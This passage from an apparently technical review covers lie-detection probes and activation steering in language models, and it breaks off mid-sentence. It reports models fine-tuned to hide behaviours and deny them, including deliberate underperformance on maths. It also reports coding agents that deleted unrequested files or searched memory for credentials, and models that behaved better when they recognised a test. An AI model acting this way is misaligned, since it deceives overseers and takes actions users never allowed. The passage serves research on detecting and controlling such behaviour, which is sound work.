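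They therefore built two new tests. For prompted lying, they took trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and combined each with one of 64 instructions to be honest or one of 64 prompts that encourage lying. For trained lying, they fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to create 13 models with hidden behaviours. One type assumes that the user is female, and another underperforms on maths questions asked in English. All 13 deny their behaviour when asked, but mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering.

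To check that these beliefs went beyond memorised responses, Cooney and colleagues gave some of the models tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. One task was to translate an English sentence into French, where the form of a verb can depend on the speaker's gender. When trained to hold a belief about the user's gender, one Qwen model acted on it in 60% of such cases and the other in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

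Cooney and colleagues compared the Apollo probe with three other detectors. The first is their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the model's activation at the token where it answers yes or no when asked whether it lied in its last message. The second is a classifier that is fitted to the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and does not use activations. The third is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's response and chain of thought.

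| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so 0.5 is chance. The figures are medians, and those for prompted lies come from the same base models. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so its scores contained some information about which responses were lies. Much of the failure came from the threshold, which was fitted to ordinary text and no longer suited these models. Someone auditing a new model would have the same problem, because they wouldn't have confirmed lies to use in setting a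 better threshold.

Cooney and colleagues also used a system prompt to make the original models hide a belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe was close to chance on these prompted lies too, so the training was not the only cause of its poor performance. It seems to have had trouble with this kind of lie. Its training examples are much more like falsehoods about trivia than denials of knowing the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. More varied training data didn't help the Apollo probe. Its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies across all the models went from 0.84 to 0.81 with the broader instructions developed by Natarajan and colleagues.

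GPT-5.5 Pro did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because it read the chain of thought, and Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief. Any test of this kind has a similar difficulty, because showing that a model is lying requires some other way to establish what it believes. Researchers can therefore only use models whose lies are detectable somehow.

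Detectors identified prompted lies more accurately in more capable models. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. Even so, the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors could contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. None of the models they tested had learned to evade a detector, so the results may be too favourable.

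### How much activations add to the model's output

When a model makes an ordinary mistake, its output often shows uncertainty. A probe may detect the same uncertainty and so appear to have found hidden knowledge. Several papers from 2026 therefore measure how much activations add to information that is easier to get.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report some of the largest gains in accuracy over a model's output. They tested five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using a form of difference in means. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation of the wrong answers from that of the correct one, then averaged these differences to get a direction. Choosing the answer with the highest score along this direction was more accurate than choosing the one with the most probable text, by 10 to 32 points on ARC-Challenge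 and 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

The comparison has the same weakness as the standard score on TruthfulQA. The gain on TruthfulQA also depended on fitting the direction to other TruthfulQA questions. A direction fitted to science questions gained only 5 to 13 points in the three models for which this test was reported. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in most of the models. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. But the TruthfulQA direction could also have learned how that dataset's correct answers are typically worded. Testing a classifier that sees only the text would help rule this out.

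The advantage disappeared when a model had to write its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had it write five answers to each trivia question and used the science direction to pick one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Always picking the best of the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute the poor result to a difference in format, because the direction was fitted on short answers and the model wrote longer ones.

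*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds a similar problem with generated text in general. Ten simple features of the visible answer predicted its correctness at least as well as probes on the activations. In a stricter test, the model judges whether a proposed position is where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. Each wrong position is the right one for another path, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. The activations contained clearly more information about correctness than the output only when the model could work out part of the answer.

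Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tried to separate what a probe detects from the confidence already visible in the output. Controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's signal across 14 models. Carmichael found that no method based on the output could recover the remaining signal, which could help catch mistakes that a model makes confidently. The amount that remained depended on the model's architecture and training.

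The question alone can also help predict whether a model will answer correctly, since models are more likely to be wrong about obscure subjects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicted whether small models would answer correctly, first from features of the prompt, including a rough category of difficulty, and then from activations. Predictions from activations were 2.4 points more accurate overall, which was within the noise, and 2.5 points less accurate on the most obscure questions. The paper suggests that correctness may be hard to read from activations because the model need not represent it. A model has to represent its decision to answer or refuse, because it makes that decision, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the world.

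*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026) measures the added value of activations most directly. It compares three detectors of wrong answers: one uses information from the output, one uses activations, and one uses both. It tests them on a Qwen model and a Llama model, using multiple-choice questions and a task where the correct label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base.

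| Task | AUROC gained by adding activations, Qwen | AUROC gained by adding activations, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | 0.0289 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's on multiple choice passed the stricter test of having a confidence interval entirely above 0.02. Activations alone detected errors better on the identifier task than on multiple choice, but adding them improved detection less on the identifier task. For Qwen, the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement. Neither task gave the model a reason to hide what it knew, so the small gains don't show how much activations would add if it were lying.

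## How a direction is used to steer a model

A researcher steers a model by changing its activations along a direction while the model runs. Zou and colleagues call this representation control, and they place more trust in a reading method if its directions also work for control. The researcher chooses an operation, which is the arithmetic that changes each activation, and a controller, which is the vector or matrix used in that arithmetic.

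### Three operations

The simplest operation adds the direction $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to every activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. A sign-dependent version checks which side of zero the activation's score lies on and pushes it further to that side:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(v \cdot h)\,v$$

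Projection removes whatever the activation has along the direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

The example uses the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a strength of 1.5 and the activation $(2, 1)$, which has a score of 2.0. Addition and the sign-dependent operation give the same result whenever the score is positive, so the table also includes an activation with a negative score.

| Operation | (2, 1), score 2.0 | (−1, 0.5), score −0.2 |
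|---|---|---|
| Addition | (2.9, 2.2), score 3.5 | (−0.1, 1.7), score 1.3 |
| Sign-dependent addition | (2.9, 2.2), score 3.5 | (−1.9, −0.7), score −1.7 |
| Projection | (0.8, −0.6), score 0 | (−0.88, 0.66), score 0 |

Adding the direction to two activations raises both their scores by the same amount. The sign-dependent operation raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, so it amplifies a distinction the model already makes. Projection sets every activation's score to zero. Zou and colleagues use it to find out what the model does worse without the direction, much as a neuroscientist uses a lesion.

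The sign-dependent operation and projection both depend on where zero lies, which can be somewhat arbitrary. LAT subtracts an average from the activation before reading a text, but Zou and colleagues' formulas for control don't include this step. If harmful requests scored around 5 along some direction and harmless ones around 3, the sign would be positive for both, so the sign-dependent operation would be the same as plain addition. Projection would move both scores to zero, which is not a normal score for either kind of request.

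### Layers and strength

A program adds the vector to the residual stream just before each chosen layer. The tutorial on vgel.me uses 13 consecutive layers of Mistral-7B's 32, ending just before the last four, with a separate vector for each layer. A vector added at one layer stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Adding similar vectors at ten layers can therefore shift the stream about ten times as far as adding one, so steering strengths are hard to compare between papers that use different layers.

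No theory determines the right layers to steer. At an early layer, the model may not represent the concept yet, and at a late layer, there are few computations left for the change to influence. Zou and colleagues steered emotions at layers where their vectors also read emotions well. To steer the 13B chat model towards honesty with contrast vectors, they used every third layer from 10 to 37 and a strength of 0.25. They chose these settings using a small set of examples the model had generated.

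The useful range of strengths can be narrow. In one example on vgel.me, Mistral-7B answers a question about what it would tell its boss after a late-night party made it late for work. With the honesty vector at a strength of −1.5, the answer is that the party was a work event. At −2, the answer includes a green sky and a trip to the moon. In another example, a pitch for a television show generated with a vector for psychedelic intoxication ends in broken characters and a long run of the letter "o".

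One likely reason for such breakdowns is that most current transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. If a vector of length 30 is added at right angles to an activation of length 10, the sum has a length of about 32, and rescaling it to length 10 shrinks the original activation to about a third of its size. If this happens at every token, later layers receive much the same vector each time, with little information about which word should come next.

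Weaker steering can also do harm because features overlap. Bartoszcze and colleagues point out that changing one representation may alter others and make the text less coherent, and that several interventions at once may reinforce or cancel one another.

Developers have set the steering strength largely by trial and error. In the steering tests for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the researchers looked for the strength that gave the largest effect without seriously degrading the text, and discarded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. They say that more systematic methods for measuring degradation and tuning the strength would increase confidence in such experiments.

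### Reading vectors, contrast vectors and LoRRA

Zou and colleagues propose three controllers. The simplest is the reading vector from LAT. It takes almost no extra computation, since the program only adds one stored vector at each chosen layer, but it shifts the activations in the same direction for every input.

A contrast vector depends on the input. The researcher runs the same text through the model with two opposed prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtracts the activations at each layer:

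$$v^c_\ell = h_\ell(x^+) - h_\ell(x^-)$$

Here $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the text with each prompt. Steering an early layer changes the activations in later ones, so contrast vectors computed in advance may no longer fit those activations. Zou and colleagues therefore steer the earliest chosen layer first, then compute the contrast vector for the next one, and so on. This takes more than three times the usual compute, because the model has to process the text with each prompt and also with neither.

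Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves this cost into training. It uses low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small correction, which for a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. Zou and colleagues used matrices with a narrow side of 8. For a weight matrix of 5,120 by 5,120, that means adjusting about 82,000 numbers instead of 26 million. They attached the adapters only to weights in the attention part of each chosen layer.

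For each training text $x$, the original model supplies a target at every chosen layer:

$$r_\ell = h_\ell(x) + \alpha v^c_\ell + \beta v^r_\ell$$

The last term is an optional reading vector. The model with adapters then processes $x$ without either of the opposed prompts, and training reduces the distance between its activations and the targets:

$$L = \sum_\ell \bigl\| m\,\bigl(h^{\text{adapted}}_\ell(x) - r_\ell\bigr) \bigr\|$$

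The mask $m$ is 0 for tokens before the response and 1 for tokens in it, so only the response counts.

Suppose an activation is $(2, 1)$ in the original model, $(2.2, 1.1)$ with the truthful prompt and $(2.0, 0.9)$ with the untruthful one. The contrast vector is $(0.2, 0.2)$. Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 0, which makes the target $(3, 2)$. If the adapted model produces $(2.6, 1.5)$, the loss is about 0.64, and further training should bring the activation closer to the target.

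In effect, LoRRA trains the model to behave as if an exaggerated version of the truthful prompt were always present. Training took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. One can then merge the correction into the original weights, so the steered model needs no more computation to run than the original. But a merged correction is harder to adjust than a vector, which a program can strengthen, weaken or switch off at any token.

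### Results from 2023

Zou and colleagues tested the three controllers on TruthfulQA with the standard scoring method. They also tested a variant of Turner and colleagues' method, which uses pairs of prompts to steer a model.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of Turner and colleagues' method | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
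| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The contrast vector's result was a record at the time, and Zou and colleagues noted that it brought a 13B model close to GPT-4 on this dataset. Prompting the model to be truthful didn't raise its accuracy.

The gain on the 13B model looks smaller when compared with asking the unsteered model to rate each answer's truthfulness, which was more accurate than LoRRA. But asking hardly helped the 7B model, so the contrast vector was far better there. The test compares only the probabilities of prewritten answers, so it doesn't show whether the steered models could still write well.

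The best results also provide little evidence about LAT, because a contrast vector doesn't use a direction fitted in advance, and neither does LoRRA when $\beta$ is 0. The reading vector was the only controller here that came from LAT, and it raised accuracy by 3.1 points on the 7B model and 6.5 on the 13B model.

An experiment on memorised text gives stronger evidence that a reading vector can have a specific effect. LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a direction for memorised quotations reduced this to 47.6%, while steering with a random vector reduced it only to 85.4%. The random vector serves as a control because any sufficiently strong change to the activations might spoil an exact quotation.

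Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA to make models act less immorally and seek less power in 30 text-based games. The 7B model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, with almost no change in the reward it earned. These modest changes show that steering can affect a series of actions as well as single answers.

Plain addition, which adds a harmfulness direction to every activation, can make the model treat harmless requests as harmful and refuse them. The sign-dependent operation is meant to strengthen the model's existing classification of each request as harmful or harmless. In tests on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, both operations made the model refuse many more harmful requests that came with a jailbreak. The sign-dependent operation preserved helpfulness slightly better than plain addition, but both left the model less helpful on ordinary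 prompts than it was without steering.

Steering one trait can also affect another. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused. Adding a sadness vector did not have this effect.

### Persona and emotion vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits. The researcher describes a trait in ordinary language, and the rest of the extraction is automatic, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The method prompts the model to act with different personalities, collects activations from the resulting samples and takes the difference in means between two groups. This is close to LAT for a function, but it uses difference in means instead of PCA.

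Researchers can use a persona vector to monitor a trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait. The textbook suggests that subtraction could correct unwanted personality changes introduced by fine-tuning. It also describes a successor project based on the Big Five, a standard five-dimension model of human personality. In that project, researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension, and found that combining them arithmetically can control several traits at once.

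In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used persona vectors and emotion vectors. It extracted the emotion vectors by contrasting activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. One aim was to learn why the model sometimes took destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers cut real sessions off just before the destructive action and let the model continue under different kinds of steering.

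Adding vectors for peaceful and relaxed states made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Anthropic had not expected the result for emotions, though it resembles the effect of steering toward happiness reported in 2023. It suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it deliberate first.

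Anthropic also compared activations in sessions without steering. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active just before a destructive action than before a harmless continuation, while negative and cautious vectors were less active. This agreement with the steering results is useful because steering may change activations in ways that don't occur in normal use. The tests used an earlier version of the model, in which destructive actions were more common.

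Another experiment on the model shows why testing a single strength can be misleading. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked. The researchers steered it along a direction for "unsafe and risky code" that they found with a sparse autoencoder. Subtracting the direction reduced the searching because the model tried ordinary methods instead. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused.

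In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of the direction increased the bad behaviour, and the model mostly refused only when more was added. Anthropic's explanation is that the direction represents both the unsafe action and a negative judgement of it, so a small addition makes the model more likely to generate the action as an option, while a large one makes the judgement strong enough to stop it.

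### Testing the effect of evaluation awareness

Developers also use steering to check their own safety tests. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and a good result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. To check for this, researchers can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. Without steering, the model wrote that it might be in a test in over 80% of them and never took a misaligned action. The researchers then steered against 14 directions, one at a time. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and four from pairs of prompts. For one of the four, they took the activation at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the corresponding activation for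 "The following is a real scenario".

Every direction tried made the model mention testing much less often. Most directions either had no effect on misaligned actions or gave rates of 1–5%. The highest rate was 8–9%, below the 11% of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. In another set of scenarios, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero under steering.

As a control, the researchers steered along ten random directions from the sparse autoencoder, which caused no misaligned actions. This suggests that the effect did not come from disruption alone. The control is weaker for the prompt-pair vectors, because their lengths varied, while the random vectors had the same length as the other autoencoder vectors. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might mix awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because the prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

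One way to check the method is to use models known to behave differently when they are being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained such models for a similar study.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used more prompts and better controls. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of prompts for three concepts: recognising a test, knowing that someone is monitoring the output, and behaving differently when observed. The researchers subtracted the activations of the paired prompts at every layer to get vectors. They then steered against each vector at a strength of one tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, roughly the most they could use without producing strange text. For comparison, they built vectors from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

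Steering against the three concepts moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations. Cooperation with users trying to misuse the model increased most, while effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less often overall than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Awareness of testing therefore seems to account for some of the model's good behaviour, but these results don't show exactly how much, because stronger steering might have had a larger effect and the vectors may capture only part of what the model represents about being tested.

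More recent system cards also use tools that put a model's internal state into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written explanation. Such tools can reveal that a model thinks it is being tested, but measuring how much this changes its behaviour requires an intervention or a comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) argues that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this change, although the card reports that awareness of testing shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts.

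### Steering in a released model

Anthropic also named steering vectors as a possible safeguard for a commercial model, Claude Fable 5. When it released the model in June 2026, the company planned to make it less useful for certain work on building highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the original system card said the safeguards would "limit effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors" or a form of fine-tuning, without notifying the user.

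*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that users objected strongly to the secrecy and that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an earlier version described the initial safeguards. Under the revised policy, requests that triggered the safeguards were visibly switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

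## Do directions that read well also steer well?

A direction can detect a concept almost perfectly and still have little effect when a researcher adds it to a model's activations. Accuracy tests are quick to run, but steering with the most accurate direction worked badly in three comparisons between 2023 and 2025. Directions found by logistic regression detected concepts about as well as those from any other method, but usually steered worse than directions found by difference in means.

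### Four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of experiment for judging a direction.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Classifies new examples by their scores | The direction tracks the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the direction and compares the model's behaviour with a baseline | Changing the direction changes the behaviour |
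| Termination | Removes the direction and measures what the model does worse | The model needs the direction |
| Recovery | Removes the concept entirely, then restores only the direction | The direction is sufficient by itself |

The recovery test resembles rescue experiments in genetics, in which a researcher disables a gene and then restores it. Zou and colleagues mostly ran the first two tests. In one manipulation, they asked a chat model for a fact about the world, and it described Mount Everest. When they subtracted the honesty vector, it said the highest mountain was in the United States.

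Each intervention has a weakness. Pushing activations strongly along a direction can take them outside their normal range. Removing a direction may have no effect if the model also holds the same information along other directions. Recovery requires removing the whole concept first, and it is hard to verify that none of it remains.

Manipulation also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the direction. *RAPTOR* (2026) steers with ridge-penalized logistic regression probes. One of its measures counts steering as successful when the probe's own probability ends up above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, and by this measure control was nearly perfect on every dataset. But adding enough of a probe's weights to an activation always raises that probe's score, whether or not later layers respond. The median steering strength was modest, between about 4 and 12 depending on the setting, but the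 largest was 249. The vectors also changed the sentiment of generated text more than a rival method did, at comparable quality, which is a more informative result.

### Five directions for utility

Zou and colleagues applied the first three tests to their five ways of finding a utility direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. For the correlation test, they used each direction to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one twice for 40 tokens, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier scored both continuations. The vector succeeded on a scenario if the continuation steered towards high utility scored higher, so a useless vector would succeed about half the time. For termination, they projected the direction out of the activations and measured how far accuracy fell.

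Logistic regression classified the scenarios most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed the model's behaviour. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" did well at reading and steering, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. PCA and k-means had a substantial effect in all three tests, and difference in means did best overall.

The termination test favours difference in means by construction, because Belrose's result on erasing a concept applies to exactly that direction, at least on the data used to compute the means. The utility activations were also an easy case for PCA, because one component dominated their variance.

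The sentiment classifier is an imperfect measure of utility. A vector that only made the model's wording more cheerful would score well, even if the events described were no better for anyone. "Love" minus "Hate" is close to a pure sentiment direction, so its success at steering is not surprising. The experiment covers only one concept in one model, so it shows that a direction can be good at either reading or steering without being good at both, but not how often this happens.

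### Changing a model's true-or-false verdicts

Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth directions could change whether a model labels a statement true or false. The prompt gave two statements about Spanish words, labelled "TRUE" and "FALSE", then a third statement for the model to label. They added the direction to the activations over the third statement's last word and full stop if the statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true. Most of the directions came from statements about cities or numbers, so the experiment also tested whether the directions worked on a new topic.

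Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. The effect of making false statements look true is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

If $D$ is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering raises $D$ for false statements to 0.3, the effect is 0.7. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The formula for making true statements look false is the same, but with the two classes swapped.

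In each cell below, the first number is for making false statements look true and the second for making true statements look false.

| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 13B, CCS | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means | 70B, CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | – | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 | – |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.55 / 0.96 |
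| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | – | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 | – |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.57 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | – | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 | – |

The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally accurately, so accuracy did not predict these differences. In the first four rows, difference in means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. Almost all of its advantage was in the smaller model. Averaged over those rows, its effect in the 13B model was 0.72, compared with 0.24 for logistic regression. In the 70B model, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79. The choice of method may therefore matter less in larger models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

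Part of the gap could come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors. They made each one just long enough to raise the average false statement to the average true statement's score on its own probe. If a probe's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the difference in means $d$, the resulting vector has length

$$\|d\|\cos\theta$$

At 60 degrees to $d$, the logistic regression vector would be half as long as $d$. Only half of that length would lie along $d$, so it would push activations a quarter as far in that direction as $d$ would. A longer vector might have had more effect, but it would also have pushed activations further along other features.

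Changing the training data can improve reading but weaken steering, even when the method stays the same. Adding "smaller than" statements about numbers to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements. In the 13B model, however, it reduced the two steering effects of difference in means, from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

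The direction for likely text also steered better than the researchers expected, given that it came from nonfactual text and read truth poorly on several datasets. This is possibly because true Spanish statements are also much more probable as text than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability in LLaMA-2-70B. Pushing the model towards "probable" could then make it answer "TRUE". So even a direction that reliably changes the verdicts may not represent truth, and distinguishing truth from probability would require testing statements that are true but improbable.

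### Steering scores on AxBench

AxBench tests whether a direction can bring a concept into free-form writing. For each concept, Wu and colleagues steered the model as it answered ten general instructions in up to 128 tokens each. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half the instructions, and scored the method on the other half.

A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it related to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

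$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores, for concept, instruction and fluency, is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples scored in the same way. A model steered towards alcohol translated "good evening" into French correctly, then advised the user to drink responsibly. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave it 1.5 overall. Another model, steered towards China, answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it got 0 overall.

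| Method | Mean steering score, out of 2 | Range over the four settings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698–1.075 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA) | 0.615 | 0.580–0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.401–0.633 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.158–0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.140–0.191 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117–0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.083–0.128 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.091–0.108 |

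Wu and colleagues tested prompting by having a language model write an instruction to include the concept, which they put before the user's request. Prompting beat every other method, and its lead was much larger in the 9B model than in the 2B one. Difference in means was the best of the simple vectors but still did poorly, with a mean score of 0.239. A response scores 0 if any of its ratings is 0 and at least 1 otherwise, so at least 76% of the responses steered with difference in means scored 0. For the linear probe, at least 90% did.

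The linear probe steered badly even though it had tied with difference in means as the best detector, so the problem wasn't that it missed the concept. The likely reason is that logistic regression tilts the probe's vector, so steering with it changes other features along with the concept. The vector's length matters less here than in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, because Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each concept and method. Steering harder with a tilted vector also changes the other features more, which may ruin the text before the concept appears. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made responses follow the instruction less well with every method.

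Other results from the benchmark also suggest that better detection doesn't lead to better steering. When Wu and colleagues used labels to choose the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, mean AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

With ReFT-r1, one direction can both detect a concept and steer the model towards it. The method scores each token by its dot product with the direction, sets negative scores to zero, and uses the average of the highest scores as the steering strength. Training adjusts the direction so that the steered model gives a high probability to responses containing the concept, with a penalty that keeps the remaining scores low. ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.938, and steered more than five times as well. Ordinary probe training doesn't measure how adding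 the direction changes the model's output, so it doesn't favour directions that steer.

### The challenge over sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen argued that poor feature labels partly explained this result. AxBench had labeled features with descriptions written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and found the tags that this activity predicted best. They filtered out features that seemed to have little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

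Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result in several cases, but prompting still did better. These results improve the standing of sparse autoencoders but don't change the order of the other methods, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't retest difference in means, LAT, PCA or linear probes.

The comparison with LoRA also favours Jørgensen and Hansen's method, because they took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used the old descriptions. Prompting scored higher on the new tags, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen could also discard concepts for which no feature matched well, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards every concept on their list. When Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they couldn't steer it well.

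Dropping the filter that checked features for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen mainly because they matched a tag could still steer. A sparse autoencoder has an advantage over a linear probe in that it learns one vector for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the second vector because they don't expect the first to be a clean representation of the feature.

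### Directions that suppress what they detect

A direction that detects a concept well can also steer the model away from it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions along which examples of a concept score higher than other examples, but which make the model express the concept less when added to its activations. They call these inverted steering vectors.

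They looked for directions in attention heads, the parallel components of each layer's attention. For each head, they computed a difference in means from its output. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), refusal and truthfulness. They steered every head that detected the concept well, usually with an AUROC above 0.85, at more than 40 strengths. They discarded strengths that made the answers invalid or mostly the same.

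For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, the researchers selected the three strongest inverted vectors, which steer the model away from the concept they detect, and the three strongest regular ones. They then tested these vectors on new questions. One direction in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the steering strength rose. Most of the 45 inverted vectors showed a clear downward trend. This is good evidence that inversion is a consistent effect, though selecting the strongest cases doesn't show what share of accurate directions are inverted.

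These results are compatible with Belrose's guarantee that adding the difference in means raises the model's own reading of a concept, because the guarantee covers the whole activation that the model reads, and a head supplies only part of it. Suppose that, when the concept is present, one head adds 3 to the model's reading and another subtracts 1. The total rises by 2, as the theorem requires. The second head's output still differs between the two classes, so it can be an excellent detector, but pushing it further in the direction it moves when the concept is present lowers the reading. This is only one possible explanation, and Torop and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

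They did find a way to recognise inverted vectors without generating any text. They steer one head and measure the change in the scores of later heads that also detect the concept:

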